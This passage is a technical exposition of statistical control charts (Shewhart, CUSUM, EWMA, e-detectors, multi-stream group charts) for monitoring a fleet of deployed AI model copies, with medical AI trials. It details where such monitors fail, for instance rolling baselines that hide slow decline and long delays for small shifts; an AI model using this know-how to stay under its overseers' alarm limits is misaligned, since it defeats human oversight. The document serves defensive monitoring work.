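The centre line is the average of the remaining days. The *control limits* are three standard deviations below and above it, at 2% and 8%. The operator then plots each new day's rate and investigates any that falls outside the limits. For 475 prompts, that means fewer than 10 wrong answers or more than 38. The lower limit matters because a copy that suddenly makes far fewer mistakes has also changed.

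Shewhart originally justified limits of three standard deviations with Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at most one value in nine lies that far from the average for any distribution, normal or not. A false alarm on one value in nine would be intolerable, but most real distributions put far fewer values outside the limits. For a normal distribution, the figure is 0.27%.

### How long until an alarm

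Call the daily probability of a false alarm $\alpha$. If the days are independent, the first false alarm comes on day $n$ when $n-1$ quiet days precede it, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\alpha$. The *average run length* (ARL) is the expected number of observations before an alarm:

$$\mathrm{ARL} = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha} = \frac{1}{0.0027} \approx 370$$

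Even when false alarms average 370 days apart, many healthy copies will have one much sooner. One in ten will have one within 39 days, and half will have one within about 256. The ARL is measured in observations, not days, so a chart with the same limits and a new point every hour would give a false alarm about every 15 days.

Suppose a fault raises the copy's error rate to 6%. The upper limit is two standard deviations above the new level, so the daily chance of an alarm rises to 2.28%, and the average delay is 1/0.0228, or about 44 days. SigmaXL's *Shewhart ARL*, part of the documentation for a statistics program, gives 43.89 for a shift of this size. One such fault in ten will go undetected for 100 days or more. If the error rate rises as much on users' requests as on the probes, and the copy handles 10,000 requests a day, it will give about 4,400 extra wrong answers over the average delay.

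Larger faults are much easier to detect:

| Error rate after the fault | Chance of an alarm each day | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 0.6% | 155 days |
| 6% | 2.3% | 44 days |
| 7% | 16% | 6 days |
| 8% | 50% | 2 days |

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, explain that this kind of chart is slow to detect small changes because each decision uses only the latest point. After 30 days at 6%, the month's average is more than five standard deviations above normal, yet there is still an even chance that no single day has crossed the limit.

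The figure of 370 is a convention. Zwetsloot and colleagues say that the ARL should depend on the consequences of false alarms and missed faults in each case. False alarms could be fairly easy to handle in a fleet, because an operator can send one copy's traffic to the others and retest that copy. With nine times as many prompts, 4,275, the standard deviation falls to a third of a percentage point, so 5% and 6% are three standard deviations apart in a single retest. Running that many prompts on every copy every day would cut the delay from 44 days to 2, but would require nine times as much testing.

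### Where the textbook figures go wrong

Error counts are skewed because they can't fall below zero but can rise a long way, though the effect is modest with 475 prompts. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of wrong answers, puts the ARL at about 431 days and the delay at 32 days, compared with 370 and 44 under the normal distribution. The delay is shorter partly because the daily rate varies more at 6% than at 5%. The normal figure of 44 is still the usual benchmark for comparing charts.

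Skew also makes false alarms more common at the upper limit, which produces about five in six of them on this chart. If the copy's error rate fell to 4.5%, the average wait for an alarm would be about 470 days, longer than if nothing had changed. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn about this defect in charts that put symmetric limits on skewed data.

The problem gets worse with fewer prompts or rarer errors. SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts* advises against the usual limits when the expected number of errors is below 5. A copy that answers 50 prompts a day with a 1% error rate averages 0.5 errors a day. The upper limit, three standard deviations above the average, is 2.6 errors, and a healthy copy makes three or more about once every 72 days. There is no lower limit, because it would be negative.

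Setting the limits from percentiles of the actual distribution fixes this. For the 50-prompt copy, an alarm at four errors instead of three gives an ARL of about 627 days. The operator can't get exactly 370 because counts are whole numbers. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise against transforming skewed data to look normal before checking that the process is stable, because this can hide informative outliers. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes storing a model's baseline distribution of responses and tracking how far later responses move from it. Percentiles would also suit this measure, and its chart needs only an upper limit because a distance can't be negative.

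Correlation between one day and the next does limited harm on its own. However the days depend on each other, the chance of at least one false alarm in $m$ days can't exceed $m\alpha$. From this, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, prove that

$$\mathrm{ARL} \ge \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.0027$ the ARL is at least 186 days, half the usual figure. This bound holds only if the false-alarm probability is right for each day, and correlation between days often makes it wrong. Analysts commonly estimate the standard deviation from the differences between consecutive days. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, those differences are too small, and the estimate is about 29% too low. The limits are then so narrow that a healthy copy falls outside them about one day in 30.

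An operator can avoid that error by estimating the spread from the whole baseline period. If the data follow a regular pattern, such as a weekly cycle in server load, Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend fitting a model to the pattern and charting the residuals, which are the differences between the actual values and the model's predictions. They use one part of the baseline to fit the model and another to set the limits.

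The binomial formula also assumes that the copy's true error rate is the same every day. Suppose the rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of half a point, perhaps because batches are larger on busy days. The total standard deviation is then 1.12 points, and limits at 2% and 8% give a false alarm every 137 days. False alarms become more frequent with more data. With 47,500 prompts a day, the formula would put the limits at 4.7% and 5.3%, and a healthy copy would fall outside them on more than half of days. SPC for Excel's *Laney p control chart* likewise says that the standard assumptions tend to fail with large samples.

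One solution is an individuals chart, which treats each daily rate as a single measurement and estimates the standard deviation from the baseline instead of from the formula. David Laney's 2002 chart keeps the formula and multiplies its result by a factor estimated from the extra day-to-day variation. Both charts widen the limits, and the average delay in detecting the 6% fault grows from 44 to 57 days.

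With fixed prompts, the formula can also overestimate the daily variation. Suppose a copy has a 1% error rate on 90% of the prompts and a 41% error rate on the rest. Its average error rate is still 5%, but the daily standard deviation is only 0.83 points because most of the answers are predictable. The formula's limits of 2% and 8% would then take about 120 days to detect a rise to 6%, while limits set from the baseline data would take about 28. Fixed prompts can therefore speed up detection if the operator measures the variation.

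Estimating the standard deviation accurately takes a long time. An estimate from 10 days of data is typically wrong by about 24%. If the estimate is 20% too low, a healthy copy gives a false alarm every 61 days on average. If it is 20% too high, false alarms come about every 3,100 days, but the 6% fault takes about 215 days to detect. After 200 days of data the typical error is still 5%, so the true average time between false alarms could be anywhere from about 230 to 610 days. Zwetsloot and colleagues conclude that a chart needs an impractically large baseline to perform as if the operator knew the true values.

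An operator can partly make up for a short baseline by using data from the whole fleet. If 100 copies run on the same type of chip, 20 days give 2,000 daily values, and the operator can measure the variation within each copy and pool the results. Each copy's centre line still depends on its own 20 days, so it has a typical error of 0.2 points.

Baselines also go out of date. A planned software update can shift the normal level, so an operator who updates the fleet every few weeks will never have 200 comparable days. Self-starting charts begin after a few observations and revise their limits with every point that raises no alarm. Zwetsloot and colleagues caution that these charts depend heavily on the first few values and on strict assumptions that may be impossible to verify. A slow drift can also go undetected, because each slightly worse day becomes part of the baseline.

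### Run rules and their price

Engineers have long tried to speed up the Shewhart chart by looking for suspicious patterns inside the limits. SQC Online's *Western Electric Company (WECO) Rules* lists three that supplement the basic limits. In the 475-prompt example, and on the side of the chart that matters for a rising error rate, they raise an alarm when:

- two of the last three days are above 7%,
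- four of the last five days are above 6%, or
- eight days in a row are above 5%.

The four-in-five rule shows why this helps. On a healthy copy, the chance that the daily error rate is above 6% on at least four of five given days is about 0.3%. Once the fault has raised the underlying error rate to 6%, half of all days are above that line, and the chance is 19%.

Each extra rule adds its own false alarms. SigmaXL simulated a set of eight rules that includes the two-in-three and four-in-five patterns. The average run length (ARL) of a healthy process fell from 370 points to about 88.5, so there were 4.2 times as many false alarms as with the basic rule. However, the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation also fell, from 44 points to about 9.7.

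An operator who accepts a false alarm every 88.5 days could instead narrow the limits to about 2.5 standard deviations, which would cut the delay to about 16 days. The runs rules give a shorter delay than that, so they do benefit from the earlier data. Their effect is harder to calculate because the chance of an alarm now depends on the preceding days, and the ARL is no longer $1/\alpha$. *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (1987) solved this with Markov chains that track the recent points counting towards each rule. CUSUM and EWMA charts use past data more systematically than a list of patterns can.

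In a fleet of 100 copies, a false alarm every 88.5 days on each chart adds up to more than one a day.

### What to average together

An operator with 475 copies could send one prompt a day to each copy and plot the fleet's daily average. As long as every copy is healthy, this chart has the same centre line and limits as a chart of one copy's average over 475 prompts a day.

Suppose one copy starts getting everything wrong. On its own chart, the error rate jumps from 5% to 100% on the first day. The fleet average rises by only 0.2 points, which shortens the expected time to an alarm from 370 days to 308, so the fleet chart is almost useless for this fault. But if an update raises every copy's error rate by 1 point, the fleet chart detects the change in 44 days on average, using 475 prompts a day in total. Separate charts for all the copies would need 225,625 prompts a day.

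A subgroup is the set of observations used to calculate one point on a control chart. Zwetsloot and colleagues describe *rational subgrouping* as choosing subgroups so that a fault creates differences between them rather than within them. Each subgroup should therefore contain answers from only one copy when the goal is to find a single bad copy.

A subgroup drawn from the whole fleet can still reveal one bad copy if the operator charts its spread as well as its average. If the operator measures the log probability of a token on 100 copies, and one copy is off by ten times the normal standard deviation, the fleet average moves by only one standard error. But the standard deviation across copies rises by about 41%, nearly six of its own standard errors. This doesn't work with right-or-wrong answers, because the share of wrong answers already determines their spread.

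Averaging over time involves a similar choice. A chart of weekly averages would raise a false alarm only once every seven years, and would detect the 6% fault in about 19 days if the fault began at the start of a week. But if a copy's error rate rose to 10% for one day, a daily chart would raise an alarm more than nine times out of ten, and the weekly chart about one time in seven.

### Changed or unacceptable

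A control limit is calculated from a copy's past behaviour, whereas a quality threshold is based on what its users need. Suppose an operator accepts error rates of up to 7%. A copy that goes from 5% to 6% is still acceptable, but something has changed it, perhaps a failing chip or an altered system prompt. Another copy has had a wrong setting since its first day and had a 9% error rate throughout its baseline period. Its control limits are about 5% and 13%, so it can stay in control indefinitely while making more errors than the operator accepts.

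A threshold is a poor substitute for a control limit. The 7% threshold is two standard deviations above the normal level, so a healthy copy would cross it by chance about once every 44 days on average. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry sources, finds that conventional thresholds are still used to monitor cost, delays and failures in generative AI. Only nine of the sources it covers tested their methods in live production, so there is little evidence of how well these methods work there.

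Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend wider limits where small changes do no harm, so that alarms reflect practical importance. This is sensible for a machine whose product is well within tolerance, but riskier for a copy that somebody may have tampered with, because a 1-point change on the probes could be the only visible sign of much worse behavior on other inputs.

The copy with the wrong setting is easier to catch, because the operator can compare the baseline's average error rate with the quality threshold before using the baseline to set control limits. Over 20 days the average has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so an error rate of 9% would be clearly above the 7% threshold.

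## Detecting small shifts that persist

The Shewhart chart takes 44 days on average to detect a copy whose error rate has risen from 5% to 6%. The CUSUM and EWMA charts also use data from earlier days, and they detect the same fault in about 10 days without raising more false alarms.

### Adding up the evidence

CUSUM is short for cumulative sum. E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for factory inspection. Write $f_0$ for the probability distribution of a day's result on a healthy copy, and $f_1$ for its distribution on a copy with some particular fault. The evidence in the result $x_t$ of day $t$ is the log-likelihood ratio

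$$\ell_t = \log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}$$

which is positive when the fault makes that result more likely. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains why this is such a useful quantity: its average is below zero on a healthy copy and above zero on a faulty one. The average on the faulty copy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence of the change each observation provides:

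$$D = \sum_x f_1(x)\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

An operator who knew that the fault began on day $s$ could simply add up the evidence from day $s$ onwards. Since the operator doesn't know, CUSUM tries every possible starting day and keeps the largest total, or zero if all the totals are negative. This needs very little work, because the best total today is either yesterday's best plus today's evidence, or zero:

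$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ell_t), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The chart raises an alarm when $W_t$ passes a threshold $h$.

For normally distributed results whose mean moves from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_1$, the evidence is

$$\ell_t = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(x_t - \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\right)$$

With 475 prompts a day, the daily error rate has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so the daily increment for detecting a rise from 5% to 6% simplifies to $x_t - 5.5$, where $x_t$ is that day's error rate in percent. The operator adds this increment to a running total each day and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative.

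In this invented example, the fault begins on day 3 and the threshold is 4.8. The last column is for the EWMA chart, described next.

| Day | Error rate (%) | Change in sum | CUSUM | EWMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | −0.9 | 0 | 4.96 |
| 2 | 5.7 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 5.03 |
| 3 | 6.5 | +1.0 | 1.2 | 5.18 |
| 4 | 5.3 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 5.19 |
| 5 | 7.2 | +1.7 | 2.7 | 5.39 |
| 6 | 5.9 | +0.4 | 3.1 | 5.44 |
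| 7 | 4.8 | −0.7 | 2.4 | 5.38 |
| 8 | 6.3 | +0.8 | 3.2 | 5.47 |
| 9 | 5.7 | +0.2 | 3.4 | 5.49 |
| 10 | 6.5 | +1.0 | 4.4 | 5.60 (alarm) |
| 11 | 6.3 | +0.8 | 5.2 (alarm) | 5.67 |

No daily value comes near the Shewhart limit of 8%, and none of the three supplementary run rules would have raised an alarm either. The CUSUM also gives a rough start date for the fault. It was last at zero on day 1, which suggests that the fault began on day 2, one day before it actually did.

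To also catch falls in the error rate, the operator runs a second sum that adds $4.5 - x_t$. In the usual notation, this pair of charts has $k = 0.5$, where $k$ is the distance in standard deviations from the normal level to the halfway point.

### How much faster it is

There is no simple exact formula for the average run length of a CUSUM, so engineers usually find it by simulation or numerical methods. An approximation due to David Siegmund is good enough here. If the sum changes by $\Delta$ standard deviations a day on average, then

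$$\mathrm{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166$$

where the 1.166 allows for the sum overshooting its threshold. On a healthy copy $\Delta$ is $-0.5$. A threshold of 4.77 then gives a false alarm every 743 days on each of the two sums, or every 371 days on the pair, which matches the Shewhart chart. Once the error rate is 6%, $\Delta$ is $+0.5$ and the average delay is 9.9 days. The set of eight run rules that SigmaXL simulated had about the same delay, but with a false alarm every 88.5 days.

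The advantage depends on the size of the fault:

| Error rate after the fault | Shewhart chart | CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 155 days | 35 days |
| 6% | 44 days | 10 days |
| 7% | 6 days | 4 days |
| 8% | 2 days | 2 to 3 days |

The Shewhart chart is slightly better for large faults, because it can raise an alarm on the first day, whatever the earlier results were. Many engineers run both.

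The EWMA chart (exponentially weighted moving average) plots a running average in which recent days count most:

$$E_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)E_{t-1}, \qquad E_0 = \mu_0$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, each day has 90% of the weight of the day after it, and about half of the total weight falls on the latest week. If the days are independent, the variance of $E_t$ is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights, so the control limits are

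$$\mu_0 \pm L\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right]}$$

The bracketed term narrows the limits in the first few weeks. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $L = 2.7$, which also gives a false alarm about every 370 days, the limits settle at 4.38% and 5.62%. On day 10 of the invented example the upper limit is still 5.58%, so the EWMA raises its alarm a day before the CUSUM. If a fault begins after the limits have settled, the average's expected value climbs from 5% towards 6% and passes 5.62% on the tenth day of the fault. A tuned EWMA is therefore about as fast as CUSUM on this fault. A smaller $\lambda$ suits smaller shifts, and $\lambda = 1$ turns the EWMA back into a Shewhart chart.

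EWMA has one weakness that CUSUM lacks. If chance has brought the average down to 4.4% when the fault begins, the average has twice as far to rise, and its expected value takes about 14 days to pass the limit. The CUSUM avoids this delay because it never falls below zero.

### What the mathematics guarantees

Page designed the CUSUM chart to be practical, and others later proved it optimal by one criterion. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a chart by its worst-case delay, which is the average delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the most misleading possible data. He showed that, in the limit of a very long ARL, no method with the same ARL has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion for every ARL.

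Both results assume independent observations and a sudden, permanent change, with $f_0$ and $f_1$ known exactly. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) points out that they apply to the true log-likelihood ratio and aren't guaranteed for a chart that uses an approximate one. An operator rarely knows $f_1$, because faults vary in size. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes a common solution, which is to replace the 6% with the error rate that best fits the recent data. For many standard distributions, this version is also optimal in the limit.

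Halme and Koivunen simulated a shift of half a standard deviation with an ARL of 1,000. CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but the Shiryaev–Roberts chart detected the shift faster when it came later in the run. That chart adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting days, whereas CUSUM takes only the largest. Most faults in a fleet will probably occur in copies that have been running for a while, so the Shiryaev–Roberts chart may suit an operator better.

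Lorden's work also sets a limit on speed. For any method with an average run length of $\gamma$, the worst-case delay is at least

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{D}\,\big(1 + o(1)\big)$$

where $o(1)$ is an error that vanishes as $\gamma$ grows. The formula can be applied to single questions. When the error rate goes from 5% to 6%, each wrong answer adds $\log(0.06/0.05) = 0.182$ to the evidence and each correct answer subtracts 0.0106, so $D$ is 0.00099 per question. With an ARL of one million questions, $\log\gamma/D$ is about 14,000 questions. For a rise from 5% to 5.1% it is about 1.3 million.

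The second figure can't be a true minimum, because a rule that ignored the answers and raised an alarm at random, once in a million questions, would have an average delay of one million. The error that should vanish is still large here, because a single question carries so little evidence that even a million questions are too few to make it negligible. A more accurate approximation, for a CUSUM that looks only for increases, gives a delay of about 6,000 questions for 6% and 160,000 for 5.1%. At 475 questions a day, that is 13 days and 11 months, with a false alarm about every six years. The theorem is more reliable for estimating how much the delay grows as false alarms become rarer. Making them ten times rarer adds $\log(10)/D$ to the delay in the long run, or about 2,300 questions for the larger fault.

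The gap between the two faults comes from a square. For small shifts,

$$D \approx \frac{(p_1-p_0)^2}{2p_0(1-p_0)}$$

After $n$ questions, the expected number of extra wrong answers is proportional to $n$ times the shift, while the chance variation in the count grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. A shift one tenth as large therefore needs about 100 times as many questions to stand out equally well (the exact ratio here is 95). With the ARL fixed at a million questions, the detection delay is only about 27 times as long, but the chart for the smaller fault is much worse because its delay is a sixth of the time between false alarms. To detect a 5.1% error rate as quickly and reliably as a 6% error rate, the operator would have to send 45,000 prompts a day instead of 475.

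### Baselines that are wrong, and baselines that move

Because a CUSUM is sensitive to small persistent shifts, small errors in its baseline also cause false alarms. A baseline averaged over 20 days is typically off by 0.2 percentage points. If the true rate is 5.2% and the operator has set the centre line at 5%, the Shewhart chart gives a false alarm every 308 days on average instead of every 370. The CUSUM pair gives one every 164 days instead of about every 370.

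Correlation between days is also more harmful. When neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further day, the variance of a long sum is three times as large as with independent days. The accumulated noise is then about 1.7 times as large, so a threshold of 4.77 is much too low.

It is tempting to solve the baseline problem by letting the baseline roll forward, so that the chart compares each day with the average of the previous seven. This adapts to software updates and needs no long study period. It also hides slow decline. Suppose a copy's error rate rises by 0.1 standard deviations a day. The seven earlier days are on average four days old, so today's rate is expected to be only

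$$0.1 \times \frac{1+2+\dots+7}{7} = 0.4$$

standard deviations above the rolling mean. The gap stays at 0.4 however long the decline lasts.

A CUSUM on these differences subtracts 0.5 a day but gains only 0.4 on average, so the sum keeps falling back to zero and only a run of noise can trigger an alarm. A Shewhart chart on the same differences does little better. Its chance of an alarm is about 0.47% a day, compared with 0.27% for a healthy copy, so an alarm takes about 210 days on average. By then, if the noise stays the same, the copy's error rate has risen from 5% to about 26%.

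A fixed baseline largely removes the problem. The CUSUM begins to rise once the drift exceeds 0.5 standard deviations, on about the sixth day, and passes its threshold after roughly two weeks, when the error rate is about 6.4%. If updates make a permanent baseline impossible, the operator can limit resets to deliberate changes and compare the new level with the old one each time. The operator can also leave a gap between the baseline period and the present. If the baseline week ended 28 days ago, the same drift eventually puts today's rate 3.1 standard deviations above the baseline.

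The choice of what a CUSUM adds up can cause similar trouble. *Sustaining model performance for covid-19 detection from dynamic audio data* (2024) used a CUSUM to monitor the distance between old and new recordings for a model that detects COVID-19 from sound. The chart added up relative changes from one value to the next, with a tolerance for small ones, so a decline that stayed within the tolerance at every step would presumably never accumulate.

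Continual retraining can also delay or prevent an alarm, though this is less worrying than when a rolling baseline does so. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which a CUSUM monitored medical models while the relation between patients and outcomes changed. When the change was large, retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 observations. When it was small, the alarm came in fewer than half of the runs, often because retraining had already repaired the model, which made the missing alarm harmless. A rolling baseline prevents the alarm by adjusting the standard of comparison, which leaves the fault in place.

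### When the distribution is unknown

The charts described so far require data with a normal distribution, or at least a known one. A judge model's scores or the distances between texts may not follow a convenient distribution, so an operator may instead run an ordinary significance test every day.

If a daily test has a 5% false-alarm rate and uses fresh data each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks and 95% after 60 days. If each test instead uses all the data collected so far, false alarms accumulate more slowly, but the test is still certain to report a change eventually, even if nothing has changed. Li's 75% false-alarm rate from repeated testing shows that this is a practical problem. Making each test stricter controls the overall false-alarm rate, but Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, expects this to be more cautious than necessary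 because it ignores how successive results depend on each other.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, offer a method that keeps its guarantee without a known distribution. An e-detector is a running quantity $M_t$, never negative, that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

as long as nothing has changed, for every rule $\tau$ that decides when to stop using only the data so far. The rule for an alarm is to stop when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. The guarantee follows in one line. At the moment of the alarm $M_\tau$ is at least $1/\alpha$, so

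$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \le \mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau] = \mathrm{ARL}$$

The easiest way to build one is to imagine a gambler who bets that the copy has got worse. Let $x_t$ be 1 if answer $t$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Before each question the gambler adds one new unit of money to the pot and bets all of it, and the result multiplies the pot by $1 + c(x_t - 0.05)$:

$$M_t = (M_{t-1} + 1)\big(1 + c\,(x_t - 0.05)\big), \qquad M_0 = 0$$

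If the chance of a wrong answer is at most 5%, the bet is fair at best, so the pot grows on average by no more than the one unit the gambler puts in per question. It therefore takes at least a million questions on average for the pot to reach a million. This holds even if the answers are not independent, as long as each has at most a 5% chance of being wrong given all the earlier ones.

The stake $c$ affects the speed of detection but not the guarantee. For a copy whose error rate has risen to 6%, the best stake is $0.01/(0.05 \times 0.95) \approx 0.21$. A wrong answer then multiplies the pot by 1.2 and a correct one by 0.9895. These factors are the likelihood ratios 0.06/0.05 and 0.94/0.95, so for right-or-wrong answers this e-detector is the Shiryaev–Roberts chart, with a guarantee that holds under weaker assumptions.

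The guarantee also adds little delay. With the alarm threshold at one million, the average delay is about 6,400 questions, compared with 6,000 for a CUSUM whose threshold relies on knowing the distribution. Shin and colleagues also describe a CUSUM-style e-detector that counts only the starting day with the strongest evidence. It has the same guarantee, but its delay at the same threshold is about 12,900 questions. The sum is faster because each question carries so little evidence that thousands of starting days look almost equally plausible, and the sum counts all of them.

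If the size of the fault is unknown, the operator can run several e-detectors with different stakes and average them, because the average is also an e-detector. If one of ten stakes is close to the best, averaging delays detection by at most about 2,300 questions, or five days.

With fixed probe prompts, a healthy copy might get a few hard ones wrong 41% of the time. The "at most 5%" condition then fails on those prompts, even though the copy's overall error rate is 5%. Drawing each prompt at random restores the condition. Alternatively, the operator can treat the whole day's error rate as a single value between 0 and 1, which also works for judge scores. The bet must then allow for far more variable results than actually occur, so in the running example it yields only about a third as much evidence per day.

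An e-detector still depends on its baseline. If a healthy copy's true rate is 5.2%, the bet against 5% is favourable and the guarantee no longer holds. Betting against 5.5% instead leaves a margin for error, but it lengthens the delay in detecting a rise to 6% to about 21,000 questions, or 44 days. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove that some added delay is unavoidable. When the operator knows only that the normal distribution belongs to some class, Lorden's bound still holds, with $D$ replaced by its smallest value over the class. The delay therefore depends on the normal behaviour that most resembles the fault. Ram and Ramdas also construct a detector that attains the bound in the limit for any measurement with a limited range. For an operator with no usable baseline, *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*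 (2022) describes a method that looks for a change from any average to any other.

Shin and colleagues take their main real example from basketball. They tracked the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning or losing margin in each game from 2010, assuming only that no margin exceeds 80 points and that a weak team loses by at least 1 point on average. With a guaranteed ARL of 1,000 games (more than ten seasons), the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

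A guaranteed ARL still allows false alarms, and a chart that runs long enough will raise one. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) contrasts guaranteeing an ARL with limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which often means taking longer to detect a shift. This stricter standard suits a single investigation better than permanent monitoring, and most of the medical studies below use a version of it over a fixed period.

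### Trials on deployed models

Much of the published testing of these charts on AI systems comes from medicine. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, compared a Shewhart chart with a CUSUM on simulated streams of 100 medical images a day for 60 days. They measured how closely each day's input images resembled the model's training data. Up to 1% of the images were of the wrong kind in the first month, and 3% to 5% in the second. The Shewhart chart raised its first alarm on day 34 and then stayed mostly within its limits. The CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the increase.

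In a second test, with chest X-rays, the CUSUM caught the change on the day it happened. In a third, where X-rays of children appeared among those of adults, it was again fast but also gave false alarms before the change. The tests usually used a threshold of 4 standard deviations with $k = 0.5$, which by Siegmund's approximation gives a false alarm every 170 days on average, so there was about a 16% chance of at least one in the first 30 days. Each test used a single simulated stream, so the results illustrate the difference between the charts but measure it only roughly. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) tracked a model's sensitivity, the share of cancers it finds, and reports few false alarms and a short delay in detecting simulated declines.

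In the most recent trial, reported in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial chest X-ray programs on stored images from two British hospital trusts. For each finding a program could report, they used baseline cases to estimate how likely a positive result was for a patient of a given age and sex. A CUSUM then added up the evidence that the odds of a positive result had doubled or halved. Adjusting for age and sex only partly corrects for a changing mix of patients, because patients also differ in other ways.

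The researchers set each chart's threshold with 5,000 simulated runs, so that the chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole study. Four charts signalled a change. One program began reporting upper airspace opacity more often, and aortic arch calcification and an unfolded aorta less often. The other began reporting masses in the middle of the chest more often. Neither vendor updated its program during the study.

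It is hard to know whether any of the four signals was real. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts and say that some signals may be chance. Two programs with 20 findings each would need 80 charts to cover both directions, and if each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would produce four on average. The study was also small. The CUSUM results come from the 898 images at one trust, because the system had already deleted the other trust's monitoring data under a 30-day limit. For a finding present in 5% of images, doubling the odds means a rise to 9.5%. The study could not have reliably detected a rise to 6%, because even if it had lasted for all 898 images, the typical evidence would have favoured a change by only 2.4 to 1.

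Feng and colleagues trained a model to predict nausea after surgery, using records from the University of California, San Francisco, and monitored it through the COVID-19 pandemic with a CUSUM. The first 200 patients served as the baseline, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole period was 20%. The chart began rising in May 2020 and signaled an alarm late that year. A real decline in the model's performance is plausible, because the hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, but the chart can't distinguish between these causes. The method keeps re-estimating the baseline as data arrive and widens the chart's limits to allow for the uncertainty. Even so, it gave more false alarms than intended in simulations with a short initial baseline.

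When a medical model predicts a high risk, doctors act on the prediction and may prevent the bad outcome, which makes the model look wrong. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, and compares six ways to monitor it. The same could happen with a language model's live traffic, if users who get poor answers from one copy stop bringing it their hard problems. The copy's measured error rate would then fall. Probe prompts avoid this problem because nobody's reaction to an answer changes the next prompt.

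Heinrichs takes up a different problem, changes that are real but too small to matter. His method raises an alarm only when a smoothed estimate of the model's quality, $\tilde\mu(t)$, differs from the baseline $\hat g$ by more than a tolerance $\Delta$ plus an allowance for noise:

$$|\tilde\mu(t) - \hat g| > \Delta + \text{allowance}$$

The allowance accounts for correlation between days and the length of the monitoring period, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in that period below a chosen level, at least with large amounts of data. His theory assumes that quality changes smoothly, although he reports that the method also copes with sudden changes and does better than the alternatives he tried. Because the baseline can be a fixed target or the average of the first period, a slow ramp eventually triggers an alarm. But an operator who tolerates a difference of 1 percentage point would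 not expect an alarm for a copy that has gone from 5% to 6%, however long the fault lasts.

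## Comparing each copy with its peers

The charts described so far compare a copy with a level set in advance, usually from its own past. An operator running many copies can also compare each one with the others at the same moment. This comparison stays current because an update or a busy day affects the other copies too. But it shows only differences between copies, so it is reliable only while most of them are working properly.

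### Filling machines and their shared level

Factories have had this problem with filling machines, which fill many bottles at once through separate heads. Every head should deliver the same amount, but one can clog while the rest work normally. Statisticians call this kind of setup a *multiple stream process*. *SPC of multiple stream processes* (Epprecht, Barbosa and Simões, 2011) gives other examples, such as a mould with several cavities.

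Boyd's *group control chart*, published in 1950, was the first method designed for multi-head machines. The inspector measures every head but plots only the highest and lowest averages. If those two are inside the control limits, all the others must be too, so a single chart can cover 100 heads or 100 copies of an AI system.

The group chart works well when the heads vary independently. They usually don't, because they draw from the same tank through the same pump, and anything that affects the liquid affects them all. *Statistical process control of multiple stream processes* (1995), by Mortell and Runger, introduced a model that allows for this. The measurement of stream $i$ at time $t$ has two components:

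$$x_{i,t} = b_t + e_{i,t}$$

All streams share the level $b_t$, which varies with standard deviation $\sigma_b$. The part $e_{i,t}$ belongs to one stream and varies with standard deviation $\sigma$. In a fleet, $b_t$ includes shifts and harmless fluctuations common to all copies, while a shift in one copy appears in $e_{i,t}$.

A group chart's limits have to allow for both kinds of variation. Suppose the common part varies twice as much as the individual part, so $\sigma_b = 2\sigma$. A single copy then has a total standard deviation of

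$$\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma^2} = \sqrt{5}\,\sigma \approx 2.24\,\sigma$$

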